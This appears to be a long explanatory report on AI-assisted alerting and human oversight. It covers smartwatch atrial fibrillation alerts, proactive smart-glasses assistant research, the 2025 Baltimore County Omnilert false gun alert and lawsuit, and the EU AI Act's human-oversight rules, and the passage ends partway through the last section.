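The share of alerted people who turn out to have atrial fibrillation varies widely between studies. *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*, a July 2026 review, gives figures for the large Apple and Huawei studies. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* followed people in Japan with high blood pressure who used a home ECG monitor. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* describes the Dutch EQUAL trial, in which people aged 65 and over with a raised risk of stroke wore an Apple Watch for six months.

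| Study | People monitored | Share alerted (%) | Confirmed among those alerted and checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Heart Study | 419,297 | 0.5 | 34 |
| Huawei Heart Study | 187,912 | 0.2 | 87 |
| Tran and colleagues | 85 | 18 | 33 |
| Japanese home monitor | 3,820 | 45 | 13 |
| EQUAL | 219 | 17 | 54 |

The rows can't be used to rank the devices, because the studies differed in who took part and how doctors confirmed the diagnosis. In the Apple study, people received a patch only after the alert. Atrial fibrillation can come and go, so some people whose patch didn't detect it may still have had it on the day of the alert. When the watch and patch recorded at the same time, 84 percent of the watch's notifications were correct, according to MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019).

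Accuracy studies can also make alerts look more reliable than they would be for a typical buyer. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* combined 26 studies in which about 11 percent of patients had the condition, a far higher share than among healthy 40-year-olds.

### What happens after the alert

An alert that leaves the decision to a doctor helps only wearers who can see one. In the Apple study, 57 percent of the notified people who answered a survey had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that half a billion watches worldwide have pulse sensors. If 0.5 percent of their owners received an alert, as in the Apple study, 2.5 million people would need a check.

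The EQUAL trial included its own follow-up. Participants recorded a 30-second ECG when they had symptoms or an alert, and two nurses reviewed the recordings within 24 hours and took suspicious ones to a cardiologist. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) reports new atrial fibrillation in 9.6 percent of the watch group and 2.3 percent of the standard-care group. More than half the episodes found with the watch caused no symptoms, so those patients would have had no reason to see a doctor. Reviewing the recordings took considerable work, however. A typical participant sent 21, which suggests roughly 4,600 in total, or about 220 for each diagnosis.

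Finding more atrial fibrillation is useful only if treating it prevents harm, and EQUAL was too small to test that. A trial of mailed ECG patches gives some reason for caution. According to the American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025), the patches led to modestly more diagnoses, but 2.7 percent of people offered them had a stroke within two and a half years, compared with 2.5 percent of those who were not. More than half of the people whose patch detected atrial fibrillation had it less than a tenth of the time, and they may gain less from treatment.

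The case is stronger for people who already have the diagnosis. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) describes a trial among patients treated with ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue to restore a normal rhythm. Those who recorded their own ECGs on a watch learned of a recurrence sooner and had less than half the other patients' rate of unplanned hospital stays. They knew what they were looking for and had a specialist to send the recording to.

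A smartwatch can miss atrial fibrillation. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports that two watches' ability to detect the condition in recent stroke patients depended largely on how long each episode lasted and how long people wore the watch. If a short episode happens at night while the watch is charging, the watch won't record it. Someone with palpitations should therefore see a doctor even if the watch has never sent an alert.

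## Smart glasses that offer help without being asked

Glasses that offer unrequested help have to infer what the wearer is doing, whether help would be useful and whether this is a good moment to give it, while a fall detector looks for only one kind of event. A wrong guess by the glasses usually does far less harm than a fall detector's needless ambulance call, but the glasses have many more chances to guess wrong. Their camera also records whoever the wearer looks at.

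Shipments of smart glasses without displays rose 210 percent in 2024, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint cited in the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026). They were 110 percent higher than a year earlier in the first half of 2025 and 139 percent higher in the second half, so shipments in 2025 were roughly seven times those of 2023. The survey lists proactive assistance under human control as a direction for future research.

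### From a camera frame to a message

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental assistant that runs on a phone, a server and augmented-reality glasses, which overlay text on the wearer's view. The assistant uses video, sound, motion and location.

Video reveals the most about what someone is doing but uses a lot of power, so ProAgent uses low-power sensors to control how often the camera takes a frame. The motion and location sensors run all the time. The camera normally takes one frame a minute, and switches to one every five seconds when the wearer is moving or near a place such as a shop, station or museum. The AI model then checks each frame. If it finds that the wearer needs help, the fast rate continues, and otherwise the camera can return to the slow rate. A long walk would keep setting off the motion trigger, so the software ignores repeated triggers of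 the same kind for 20 seconds.

A camera that takes one frame a second produces 3,600 in an hour, while ProAgent takes 170 if it spends ten minutes at its fast rate and fifty at its slow rate. At the slow rate of one frame a minute, however, the camera has only a one-in-six chance of catching something the wearer looks at for ten seconds. Compared with leaving the devices idle, ProAgent raised hourly battery consumption by 4.2 percent on the phone and 12.1 percent on one pair of glasses. The prototype still needed external batteries for long sessions.

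Suppose the wearer stops in front of some headphones. A small program identifies the objects in view and matches them to a type of situation, in this case shopping. It then loads only the wearer's stated shopping preferences, such as "I am price-sensitive", because irrelevant preferences made the predictions less accurate. A larger model receives the image, the location, the wearer's movement, any conversation and a short history of recent events. It describes the scene and decides whether the wearer needs help. If so, it chooses from 20 tools, such as price comparisons and bus timetables, and drafts a message.

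ProAgent decides separately whether to show the wearer that message. It compares successive frames to check that the view has stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the wearer is looking at the headphones and not walking past. This check can fail when someone stands in a queue facing a shelf they don't care about. ProAgent also discards a message that closely resembles a recent one.

Removing these final checks nearly doubled the number of messages but hardly changed the overall accuracy score, which combines missed needs and false detections. A developer who looked only at that score might have dropped the checks as useless.

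Suppose the glasses check 170 frames an hour for ten hours, and the wearer would welcome help ten times. If the model detects all ten occasions but also wrongly detects a need in 1 percent of the other frames, it will draft about 17 unwanted messages, and only 37 percent of its messages will be welcome. A model that is right about 99 percent of frames can still be a nuisance because occasions for help, like the falls a fall detector looks for, are rare.

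### Silence, Ask and Assist

ProAgent's software separates sensing from speaking. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) examined whether people want to control the two separately. The study tested an assistant in a web browser, so its results apply to glasses only by analogy.

In the first phase, 14 people explored a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States while thinking aloud. They believed an AI was helping them, but a researcher was watching their shared screen, listening and sending messages through a chat window. The researcher made 70 unrequested interventions, and participants took up 38 of them. The researcher sometimes said nothing, sometimes asked whether the person wanted help and sometimes helped directly. The researchers named these modes Silence, Ask and Assist.

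They then built SpotMe, a working AI assistant. Every 15 seconds, it reviews the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. It weighs the strength of the evidence, the benefit of helping, and the downsides of staying silent and of intervening, much as in Horvitz's rule. If someone says that 70 percent of the incidents involved Black people while the chart shows 35 percent, SpotMe corrects the figure without asking, because the evidence is clear and the mistake matters.

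Sixteen people used SpotMe and then inspected a log of its decisions. Afterward, they chose what it could sense and set an upper limit on what it could do. Even when SpotMe was allowed to assist, it could still ask or stay silent.

| Highest mode allowed | What SpotMe may do unprompted | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Help directly, ask first or stay silent | 7 |
| Ask | Ask first or stay silent | 4 |
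| Silence | Nothing, though it still answers questions | 2 |
| Depends on the situation | Varies | 3 |

Nine people left all three sources of information switched on, but four of them still limited SpotMe to Ask or Silence. One wanted it to keep following the work so that it would already understand the problem when asked for help. People could not make that choice with a single slider from "less proactive" to "more proactive".

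People also wanted to know why the assistant had said nothing. Three had at first taken its silence for a delay or thought it was waiting for a question. The log showed that it had assessed whether to help and had not stepped in, and all 16 rated this information as helpful. But five people still couldn't tell how SpotMe inferred their state of mind from data such as mouse movements. One asked, "How would it know I'm confused?"

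Participants disagreed about what should happen after a bad decision. One wanted to tell SpotMe, "Don't stay silent next time", while another objected when an earlier complaint seemed to affect a later decision. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend letting people judge one decision without changing the assistant's future behaviour.

Participants' choices about sensing should be interpreted more cautiously. Everyone started with all the sensors on and the limit set to Assist, and many people leave default settings unchanged. Participants also worked on the researcher's computer, so the screenshots could not capture their own files or messages. Leaving the sensors on therefore exposed little private information, much less than wearing the glasses at home would.

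### What the ratings measure

For ProAgent's evaluation, 20 students and researchers with an average age of 24 recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities. They then watched their recordings and marked the periods when they would have accepted help. ProAgent matched these periods up to 27.7 percent more accurately than competing systems. The participants then rated the help it generated for the situations they had recorded. Yang and colleagues report that 85 percent were satisfied and willing to use ProAgent in daily life, and 75 percent said it was not intrusive.

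These ratings show that the suggestions looked sensible to people who knew the situation. They are weaker evidence about interruption, because someone reviewing a message about a past shopping trip is no longer trying to find a wallet at the till. Some participants had not marked a reminder to get up from their desk as something they needed, but accepted it when they saw it. The reminder may have revealed a need they had overlooked, or they may have found it harmless, and a satisfaction score can't distinguish between the two. Even if the 20 participants had been a random sample of the population, the 17 who were satisfied would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent.

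Xu, Yang and colleagues (*Pro²Assist*, 2026) tested glasses that guide people through multi-step tasks, such as making tea or a sandwich. The software looks more closely when the wearer's head turns, which suggests that their attention is shifting. Hand movements help it judge whether a step is starting or ending. A list of the steps and a record of those completed help it distinguish similar actions, such as putting a tea bag in a mug and letting it steep. The software gives a new instruction only when it detects a change in the wearer's progress.

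In the user study, 90 percent of the 20 participants found the system useful and 95 percent rated its timing as excellent or acceptable. Twenty percent found the messages too long or too frequent, and most of them already knew the task. One person got a prompt to move on while still scooping peanut butter. The system also misclassified another person's reach for cinnamon as a reach for banana slices, but corrected the error once the person picked up the cinnamon.

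Participants could easily ignore these mistakes because they could see what they were doing, but in an unfamiliar task they might not recognise a wrong instruction. On three real tasks it had not been trained on, Pro²Assist identified the current step 82 percent of the time. Beginners found the system especially useful, but they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong, so their high ratings could include some satisfaction with bad advice.

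Researchers could test the help better by turning it on for a random half of the tasks and comparing mistakes and completion times between the two halves. They should also check whether people can do the task alone a week later, because someone who follows every prompt may finish the sandwich without learning the steps. Xu and colleagues compared their system with three others, but participants rated videos of the help, so the comparison couldn't show whether it made the task easier.

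### Letting the wearer start with one word

In *SpeechLess* (Kim, Jadeja and colleagues, 2026), the wearer has to ask for help but can leave some or all of the request unsaid. Someone at a bus stop can ask, "When does the next M11 bus arrive?", say only "bus?", or press a button without speaking. The assistant uses earlier requests made in similar places and situations to fill in what is missing. If it has little confidence in its answer, it asks the wearer for a yes or no.

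In a laboratory study, 18 people tried all three methods using a headset and a set of memories that the researchers had prepared. The mental demand scores below come from a task in which people retrieved stored information.

| What the person says | Requests handled correctly (%) | Average wait (seconds) | Mental demand (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 95.4 | 3.5 | 48 |
| A few key words | 86.7 | 5.2 | 25 |
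| Nothing | 83.3 | 2.4 | 29 |

Using key words halved how much people had to say but raised the failure rate from 4.6 to 13.3 percent. Seven people preferred key words, six preferred the full question and five preferred silence. One person found the silent method the hardest because it gave them no way to steer the assistant's reasoning.

SpeechLess avoids interrupting at a bad moment, since nothing happens until the wearer asks. But it can't help with a need the wearer hasn't noticed, and it can still guess the wrong question. The results also depended on prepared memories, which a new owner would not have.

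### Learning from people who don't exist

An assistant that offers help without being asked also needs to know its user's preferences, and a new owner may switch it off before it has learned them. Xuan, Wu and colleagues tried to solve this by training an assistant on simulated people (*After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, 2026). Their method applies to assistants in general, including glasses.

A language model wrote a week of activities for each of 1,000 fictional people, whose profiles were based on US census statistics. At suitable moments, a simulated assistant offered help. A language model playing the person then accepted or rejected the offer, gave a reason and described a better response. This produced about 100,000 training examples covering five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which parts of life matter most, how much to do without asking, how to phrase a message and how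 to adapt to the surroundings.

The trained assistant then adapts to its real user without retraining. A language model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. For each kind of preference, the software compares the average numbers for responses the user liked and disliked, and uses the difference to nudge later responses:

adjusted state = original state + sum of (strength × difference)

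If the user repeatedly asks for shorter messages, the system strengthens that adjustment, up to a limit. It weakens the adjustment when later feedback no longer supports it. If the adjustment weakened by 10 percent per interaction, it would lose half its strength after about seven interactions.

In simulations, training raised the share of correct decisions about when to intervene from 14 to 82 percent. However, the results depended heavily on which model played the user. When adapting to individual users, the assistant agreed with them about timing 88 percent of the time if GPT-4.1 played them, 55 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 percent with Llama 3.1. The Llama users nevertheless gave it the highest ratings for overall quality. GPT-4.1 also helped create the training data, so part of the assistant's apparent skill may come from having learned how GPT-4.1 simulates people.

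Adding more simulated people did not solve this. Going from 10 profiles to 100 improved the results, but going from 100 to 1,000 did not, perhaps because the extra profiles repeated the same preferences. Work also made up 24 percent of activities in the simulated weeks, compared with 6.5 percent in a matched time-use survey. The simulation also can't capture the consequences of distracting someone with a message, such as a cook burning the onions while reading it.

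Xuan and colleagues also tested the method with 34 real people, who read storyboards of everyday situations and chose between two responses. They preferred the personalised response 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. But the software had personalised those responses for fictional people rather than for the participants, so the result shows only that the responses seemed somewhat more suitable in general. In a second experiment, participants rated an assistant that adapted to their feedback higher on average for trust and satisfaction, though the groups were too small to establish the size of the benefit. The researchers conclude that simulation can prepare an assistant for tests with real users but cannot replace them.

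### Asking too often or guessing wrong

The argument against frequent questions is that answering a question takes more effort than reading a fact. A wearer can ignore a line of text showing that the train leaves in four minutes, but has to answer "Would you like help with your journey?" before getting any help. ProAgent's participants often regarded such questions as interruptions, and a SpotMe user expected repeated requests for approval to become "tedious and annoying". Showing simple information directly can therefore be less intrusive than asking first.

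Silent inference can fail because a camera misses whatever happens outside its view. Suppose a cook adds salt while looking at a phone. The camera doesn't capture this, so the glasses tell the cook to add salt, and the distracted cook adds it again. Asking "Have you already added the salt?" could prevent this. Satori, an earlier assistant that Xu and colleagues discuss, prepares the next instruction while the wearer is still working, but waits for the wearer's confirmation before delivering it. This lets the wearer correct the system but interrupts them at each step.

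It is better for smart glasses to show facts the wearer can easily ignore without asking, and to ask before an action that is hard to undo or when the camera has missed something important. Asking for confirmation at every step of making tea would be excessive, but it is reasonable to ask once whether the salt is already in the pot.

People's preferences also vary with what the assistant is doing. Some of ProAgent's participants welcomed price comparisons for expensive goods but found them unnecessary for cheap ones, and others thought the comparisons felt like advertising. One SpotMe user turned off help with interpreting data because it seemed risky to let an AI suggest what to think, but might welcome help with a broken filter. Another chose Silence but wanted an exception for serious misreadings. One level of autonomy for everything would suit few people, as with the lights and curtains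 in the Essex flat.

An assistant that learns these distinctions from what people accept and dismiss can get them wrong. For example, a shopper may accept a price comparison and buy cheaper headphones that break in a month. Khan's group treated the 38 accepted interventions as evidence that people could use that kind of help, not as proof that each one was the best choice. They also found that people often turned down a useful kind of help because it came at the wrong time.

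A dismissal is even harder to interpret than an acceptance. ProAgent can learn from a spoken comment that its wearer doesn't want bus times when walking past a particular stop. This is more precise than turning off all travel advice, but the wearer will want those bus times on a day with a sprained ankle. The persona-trained assistant treats both ignored and rejected messages as signs of dissatisfaction. But some of ProAgent's participants complained that messages were too long or disappeared too soon, so a wearer may ignore a message only because there was no time to read it. Glasses could offer two ways to dismiss a message, "not now" and "not here again", and change their future behaviour only after the second. Like the exception button on a thermostat, this would help only when people know which one they mean.

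### People in front of the camera and people who see the footage

None of these settings gives any control to the people around the wearer. Before designing SpeechLess, Kim's group asked eight people to wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses for at least six hours a day for a week. The group received five reports of bystanders who wrongly thought the wearer was recording them. A light showed when the assistant was listening, but it attracted attention without making clear what it meant. "People kept staring when the light blinked," one wearer said. The group used phones for a later trial in public, partly because glasses can draw attention even when the wearer says nothing.

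The light made wearers uncomfortable, but a less noticeable one would leave bystanders with even less information. Separate signals for listening, taking a picture and recording video would be better, although bystanders would still have to know what each one meant.

Limiting the assistant to Silence spares the wearer interruptions but doesn't protect bystanders, because the sensors stay on. At ProAgent's fast rate, the camera takes 360 frames during a half-hour train journey, even if it shows the wearer no messages. ProAgent also transcribes conversations to work out what help the wearer might need, so its data includes what a friend says to the wearer. A SpotMe user imagined her husband coming into the room and talking about something personal. She wanted the assistant to filter that out, but its only control turned the whole microphone on or off.

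A visitor to a home with cameras can ask the host to turn them off, but a passenger opposite someone wearing smart glasses may not notice the camera or have anywhere else to sit. Glasses should therefore discard images and speech they don't need for the task, even if these might be useful later. ProAgent can run on the wearer's own devices or a laptop without sending data to a remote company. This limits who receives the recordings, but the passenger still has no say in being recorded.

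If a company collects the footage, its staff or contractors may also look at it, such as to label examples for training. In the first SpotMe experiment, the 14 participants had agreed to share and record their screens, but they believed that an AI, not a person, was reading the screens and writing the messages. Someone wearing smart glasses would have no better way to tell from the assistant's answers whether a person was looking at the images.

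Operators help at the time, whereas contractors label footage later, so a contractor might see a bank card, a medical letter or someone getting undressed when it is too late to turn the camera away. ProAgent's volunteers labelled their own recordings, but a company could hardly expect every customer to do that.

A company should not treat a wearer's permission for the glasses to provide help as permission for people to view the footage. It should ask for that separately, say who will see the recordings, and let the wearer check and delete them first. The wearer can't consent for bystanders, so software should also remove faces and other people's voices before a contractor reviews the recordings.

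## School cameras that look for guns, with people checking the alerts

When software that scans school cameras for guns makes a mistake, it can bring armed police to a student who has no way to cancel the alert. Schools therefore have people check alerts before police are called. In Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, reviewers cancelled a false alert within about two minutes, but police still came and drew their guns on a teenager holding a bag of crisps.

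### Two reviews before anyone calls the police

The county's schools introduced Omnilert Gun Detect, made by a Virginia company, in 2023, and every school had it by the spring of 2024. It analyses images from security cameras the schools already owned. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports more than 7,000 cameras, while The Baltimore Banner reports 9,500, a figure from a later state investigation. The district has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with the company.

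The software searches for people and the objects around them. When an object looks enough like a gun to pass a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff check the alert before passing it on (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The alert can include video, an enlarged picture of the object and the alert's status.

The district's own safety staff then review the alert. If they validate it, their department notifies the police, and if they cancel it, no one should take further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", so principals have no part in this form of approval.

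After the incident, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the monitoring service filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district over two years required a call to the police. If both rates held, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts for the schools and fewer than four calls to the police. Guns at schools are rare, so most alerts are false, and the detector would be unusable without people to check them.

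### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside the school with three friends after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. The times below come from the district.

| Time | What happened | What people knew | Authority under the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued an alert | Five school employees and ten police employees received it | Only the safety department could validate or cancel it |
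| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it | The reviewers knew there was no threat, but the principal did not notice the cancellation | The reviewers had full authority over the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, who called the local precinct | The principal thought the alert was still active | The principal was supposed to go to the central safety staff |
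| 7:23 | The first officer arrived | The report was of a suspicious person with a weapon | The officers decided how to approach the students |

The inspector general's findings fit this order of events and help explain the gap between 7:06 and 7:17. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking to the police. By then, officers had cleared the school grounds.

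The cancellation therefore reached the principal's phone, but the principal did not learn of it in time. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, who knew the answer. If that attempt came before the principal reported the alert, one answered call would probably have prevented the whole response.

According to the students' lawyers, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, and the officer forwarded it to the county police. A screenshot doesn't update when the system changes the alert's status to "cancelled". WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

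The message also became more certain as people passed it on. The software had estimated that an object might be a gun, and nineteen minutes later an officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. A member of the police department's staff had helped cancel the alert, but that didn't help officers who learned of the case through the precinct. According to the lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, and one said after the searches, "It's the Omnilert."

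### What the investigators concluded

The inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. Investigators concluded that it "did not show any bias", because it analyses moving objects without using race or gender. They attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

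That reasoning does not rule out unequal error rates, because software that never considers race could still make more mistakes about some students, for instance if it identifies objects less accurately against darker skin in poor light. To check this, researchers would have to compare false alerts per hour of footage for different groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, who believes race played a part, also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his friends had been white, which a finding about the software can't answer.

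The inspector general was more critical of the training. The district told investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm this. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

Investigators also found that weak procedures had let people pass cancelled alerts to the police as if they were active. They recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators in November 2025.

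Sending alerts to fewer people could reduce the risk that someone acts on an alert after it has been cancelled. Suppose each recipient has a 2 percent chance of missing a cancellation. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one misses it is 26 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁵), compared with about 6 percent with three. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but over thousands of alerts, someone will eventually act on a cancelled alert.

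### Did the system work as designed?

Hoodline's *Baltimore student mistakenly confronted by police* (2025) reports that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system "functioned as intended", since its purpose is to keep people safe and informed by having a person check each alert quickly. District officials also said the technology had worked as intended.

The company's defence fairly describes the two minutes in which the school's reviewers did their job, but it doesn't cover the failure, which came after verification. It is reasonable for software to send doubtful images to a person, as long as that person's decision is final. But the notifications are also part of the product, and the inspector general found that their design could contribute to mistakes like this one.

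Outsiders can't judge how hard the image was to interpret. A company spokesman blamed the lighting and other problems with the image, but The Baltimore Banner reports that he declined to share it, citing privacy policy. Allen said the police showed it to him and "it looked like a bag of chips".

The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. A reviewer might take this to mean that nine in ten alerts with that score involve a gun. But fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts needed the police, so this seems unlikely unless alerts with high scores are much more reliable than the rest. Omnilert could check by counting how many of its 90 percent alerts involved a gun. Until it does, it would be safer not to show reviewers the number, since it may encourage automation bias.

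### Another false alarm and a gun the cameras missed

On 7 November 2025, police went to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, after another alert. *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down another school* (Gwilliam, 2025) reports that they arrived at about 5 pm and moved students elsewhere while crews searched the building. It was a false alarm. The district had held a safety meeting for staff two days earlier, but better training on cancellations would not help when reviewers can't tell from an image whether there is a gun. In those cases the procedure gives them good reason to involve the police, which leaves the question of how officers should behave when they arrive.

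Human reviewers cannot correct the system's failure to flag a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes a lawsuit by a survivor, Antonyous Henin, over the system's failure to detect the gun. According to Matthews, the suit alleges that the company didn't adequately disclose how camera placement, distance, lighting and visibility limit detection. No court has ruled on these claims.

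Reviewers see only what the software flags, so they cannot catch a gun it misses, and they can reject some of the real guns it detects. Suppose the software flags 80 percent of visible guns and each of two reviewers in turn correctly passes on 95 percent of those they see. The whole system would then report only 72 percent of visible guns (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95). A third reviewer would further reduce false alarms but lower the share of guns reported to 69 percent, so adding people is not always safer.

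There is little public evidence of successes to set against these failures. County councilman Julian Jones, who had called for a review, said the schools and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". His statement gives no date, school or weapon for any of them. Some alerts that led to police calls may have involved real guns, but the figure of less than 1 percent does not show how many.

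### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. Their lawyers describe the case in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. The four, who are all Black, allege that eight officers came, several with guns drawn, forced them all to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They also allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures to keep false alerts from causing an armed response, and that Omnilert was negligent.

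They want damages and a court order barring the county from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

The complaint alleges that more than 99 percent of the alerts in the county were false positives, which goes further than the evidence. It bases this claim on the inspector general's finding about police notifications, but an alert could be correct without requiring a police response, for example if it identified a gun carried by an officer. Matthews also points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

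*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a procedure, and the reviewers followed it. The students have a stronger argument that the procedure was inadequate, because it depended on a principal noticing a text message and the district could not document its training.

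Whether Omnilert is liable is harder to settle, because several people made decisions between its alert and the handcuffing. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026) quotes Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, who says the students' lawyers must prove a direct link between the product and the harm. She adds that what school and police officials did afterwards does not necessarily erase the company's own negligence. If it did, a company could escape responsibility for almost any false alert by having a customer review it. But if the company were liable for everything that followed, the schools and police would have less reason to fix their own part of the process.

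### How a cancellation could stop a police response

The district says it already sent the cancellation to everyone who received the alert. A better remedy would be to put the word "cancelled" across the image and video, so that anyone who enlarged the picture would see it. This would not delay the response to a real attack if the reviewers validated the alert. But if they cancelled a real alert by mistake, the label would falsely reassure everybody at once. It also wouldn't appear on screenshots taken before the cancellation.

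The district could instead allow only one named person on duty to request police because of an alert. Under that rule, the principal would have had to reach that person before anyone called the precinct. In a real attack, the person might be on another call or out of reach, so the district would also need a deputy and a phone line that somebody always answers. The rule should cover only what the software reports, so that a principal who sees a gun or hears shots can call 911 immediately.

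The police could also require a current confirmation before sending officers. A dispatcher would look up the alert by its number, see that reviewers had cancelled it at 7:06, and send nobody. Checking the alert's current status would keep the dispatcher from acting on an outdated screenshot. But if the check takes a minute, officers who would have arrived in six minutes arrive in seven. Omnilert promotes its product as a way to spot a gun before anyone fires it, and a slow check would leave officers less time to arrive before a shooting starts.

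That delay is largely avoidable. Officers could leave immediately while the dispatcher checked the alert, so the check would not slow the response to a real attack. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, which would have given the dispatcher time to call officers off, or at least to tell them that reviewers had seen no gun. Some officers would make unnecessary journeys, and the check could come too late if a patrol car was already outside the school. This still seems the best of the four arrangements, though it works only if cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system, as the Lawyers' Committee recommends.

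The lawyers also want dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. That would have helped at Kenwood even if every other safeguard had failed. Officers who know a camera may have misread an object can still approach carefully, but they have less reason to treat a group of teenagers as armed.

People should still be able to challenge a cancellation under any of these rules. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one real gun in twenty, a principal who recognises the object may be the last person able to correct them. The Lawyers' Committee would require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, which is sensible when the only evidence is the image they have already seen. Kenwood's principal, however, didn't know the reviewers had made a judgement, and so was not disputing it.

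A principal could also take a less drastic step while waiting for the reviewers, such as locking the outside doors. In a real attack, this could save more time than an early call to the police. A false alert would then frighten or inconvenience people for a couple of minutes, which is harmful if it happens often but much less so than an armed stop.

### A Wi-Fi detector and the missing figures

When a camera raises an alarm, reviewers have a picture to judge. A weapons detector based on Wi-Fi signals doesn't provide one, so staff need a camera view or a search to find out what caused the alarm. Each false alarm then takes more work to dismiss, so such a detector needs a lower rate of false alarms than a camera system. In 2026, a Hempfield school in Pennsylvania halted its trial of a Wi-Fi detector after many false alarms.

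The most basic figure missing for Baltimore County is the total number of alerts. The Baltimore Banner reports "thousands" since 2023. If there were 5,000 in two years, the 165 schools together had about seven a day, and fewer than 50 of the 5,000 required the police. A useful public record would sort the alerts into real guns, replicas, harmless objects and unresolved cases, and give the time each review took. It would also show how many alerts led to a stop or search, and the race of the students involved.

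The district can't tell from alert records alone how many guns the cameras miss. It could measure this by having staff carry dummy guns past the cameras in empty schools, at different distances and in different light. It could also check whether the Kenwood incident was the only time somebody relayed a cancelled alert, by comparing when alerts were cancelled with when schools called the police.

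## Laws that require human oversight, and evidence on how well people oversee

Baltimore County chose to have people check its gun alerts, but the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, will require human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves some medical software outside its device rules if a clinician can check the basis for each recommendation. The EU and FDA approaches both assume that a person with the right information and authority will catch a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have tested versions of that assumption since the 1940s.

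### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, who puts a system on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. These safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to do five things, which the table applies to a gun-detection camera.

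| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that it misses guns in poor light |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high score doesn't prove the object is a gun |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know how many alerts with that score turn out to be real |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Cancel an alert |
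| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Switch off the detector while the cameras keep recording |

The law names a psychological bias, which is unusual, but the duty it attaches is weak. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. People can know about a bias and still show it, just as they still see an optical illusion after someone has explained it.

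Meeting the requirement for a safe halt can take more than switching a device off. Stopping an insulin pump, for instance, is safe only if the wearer has another way to get insulin.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will accept one in a hundred. If a blurred picture misleads them both, that figure could stay close to one in ten. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match in those settings can lead to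 an arrest.

### Which everyday systems are high-risk

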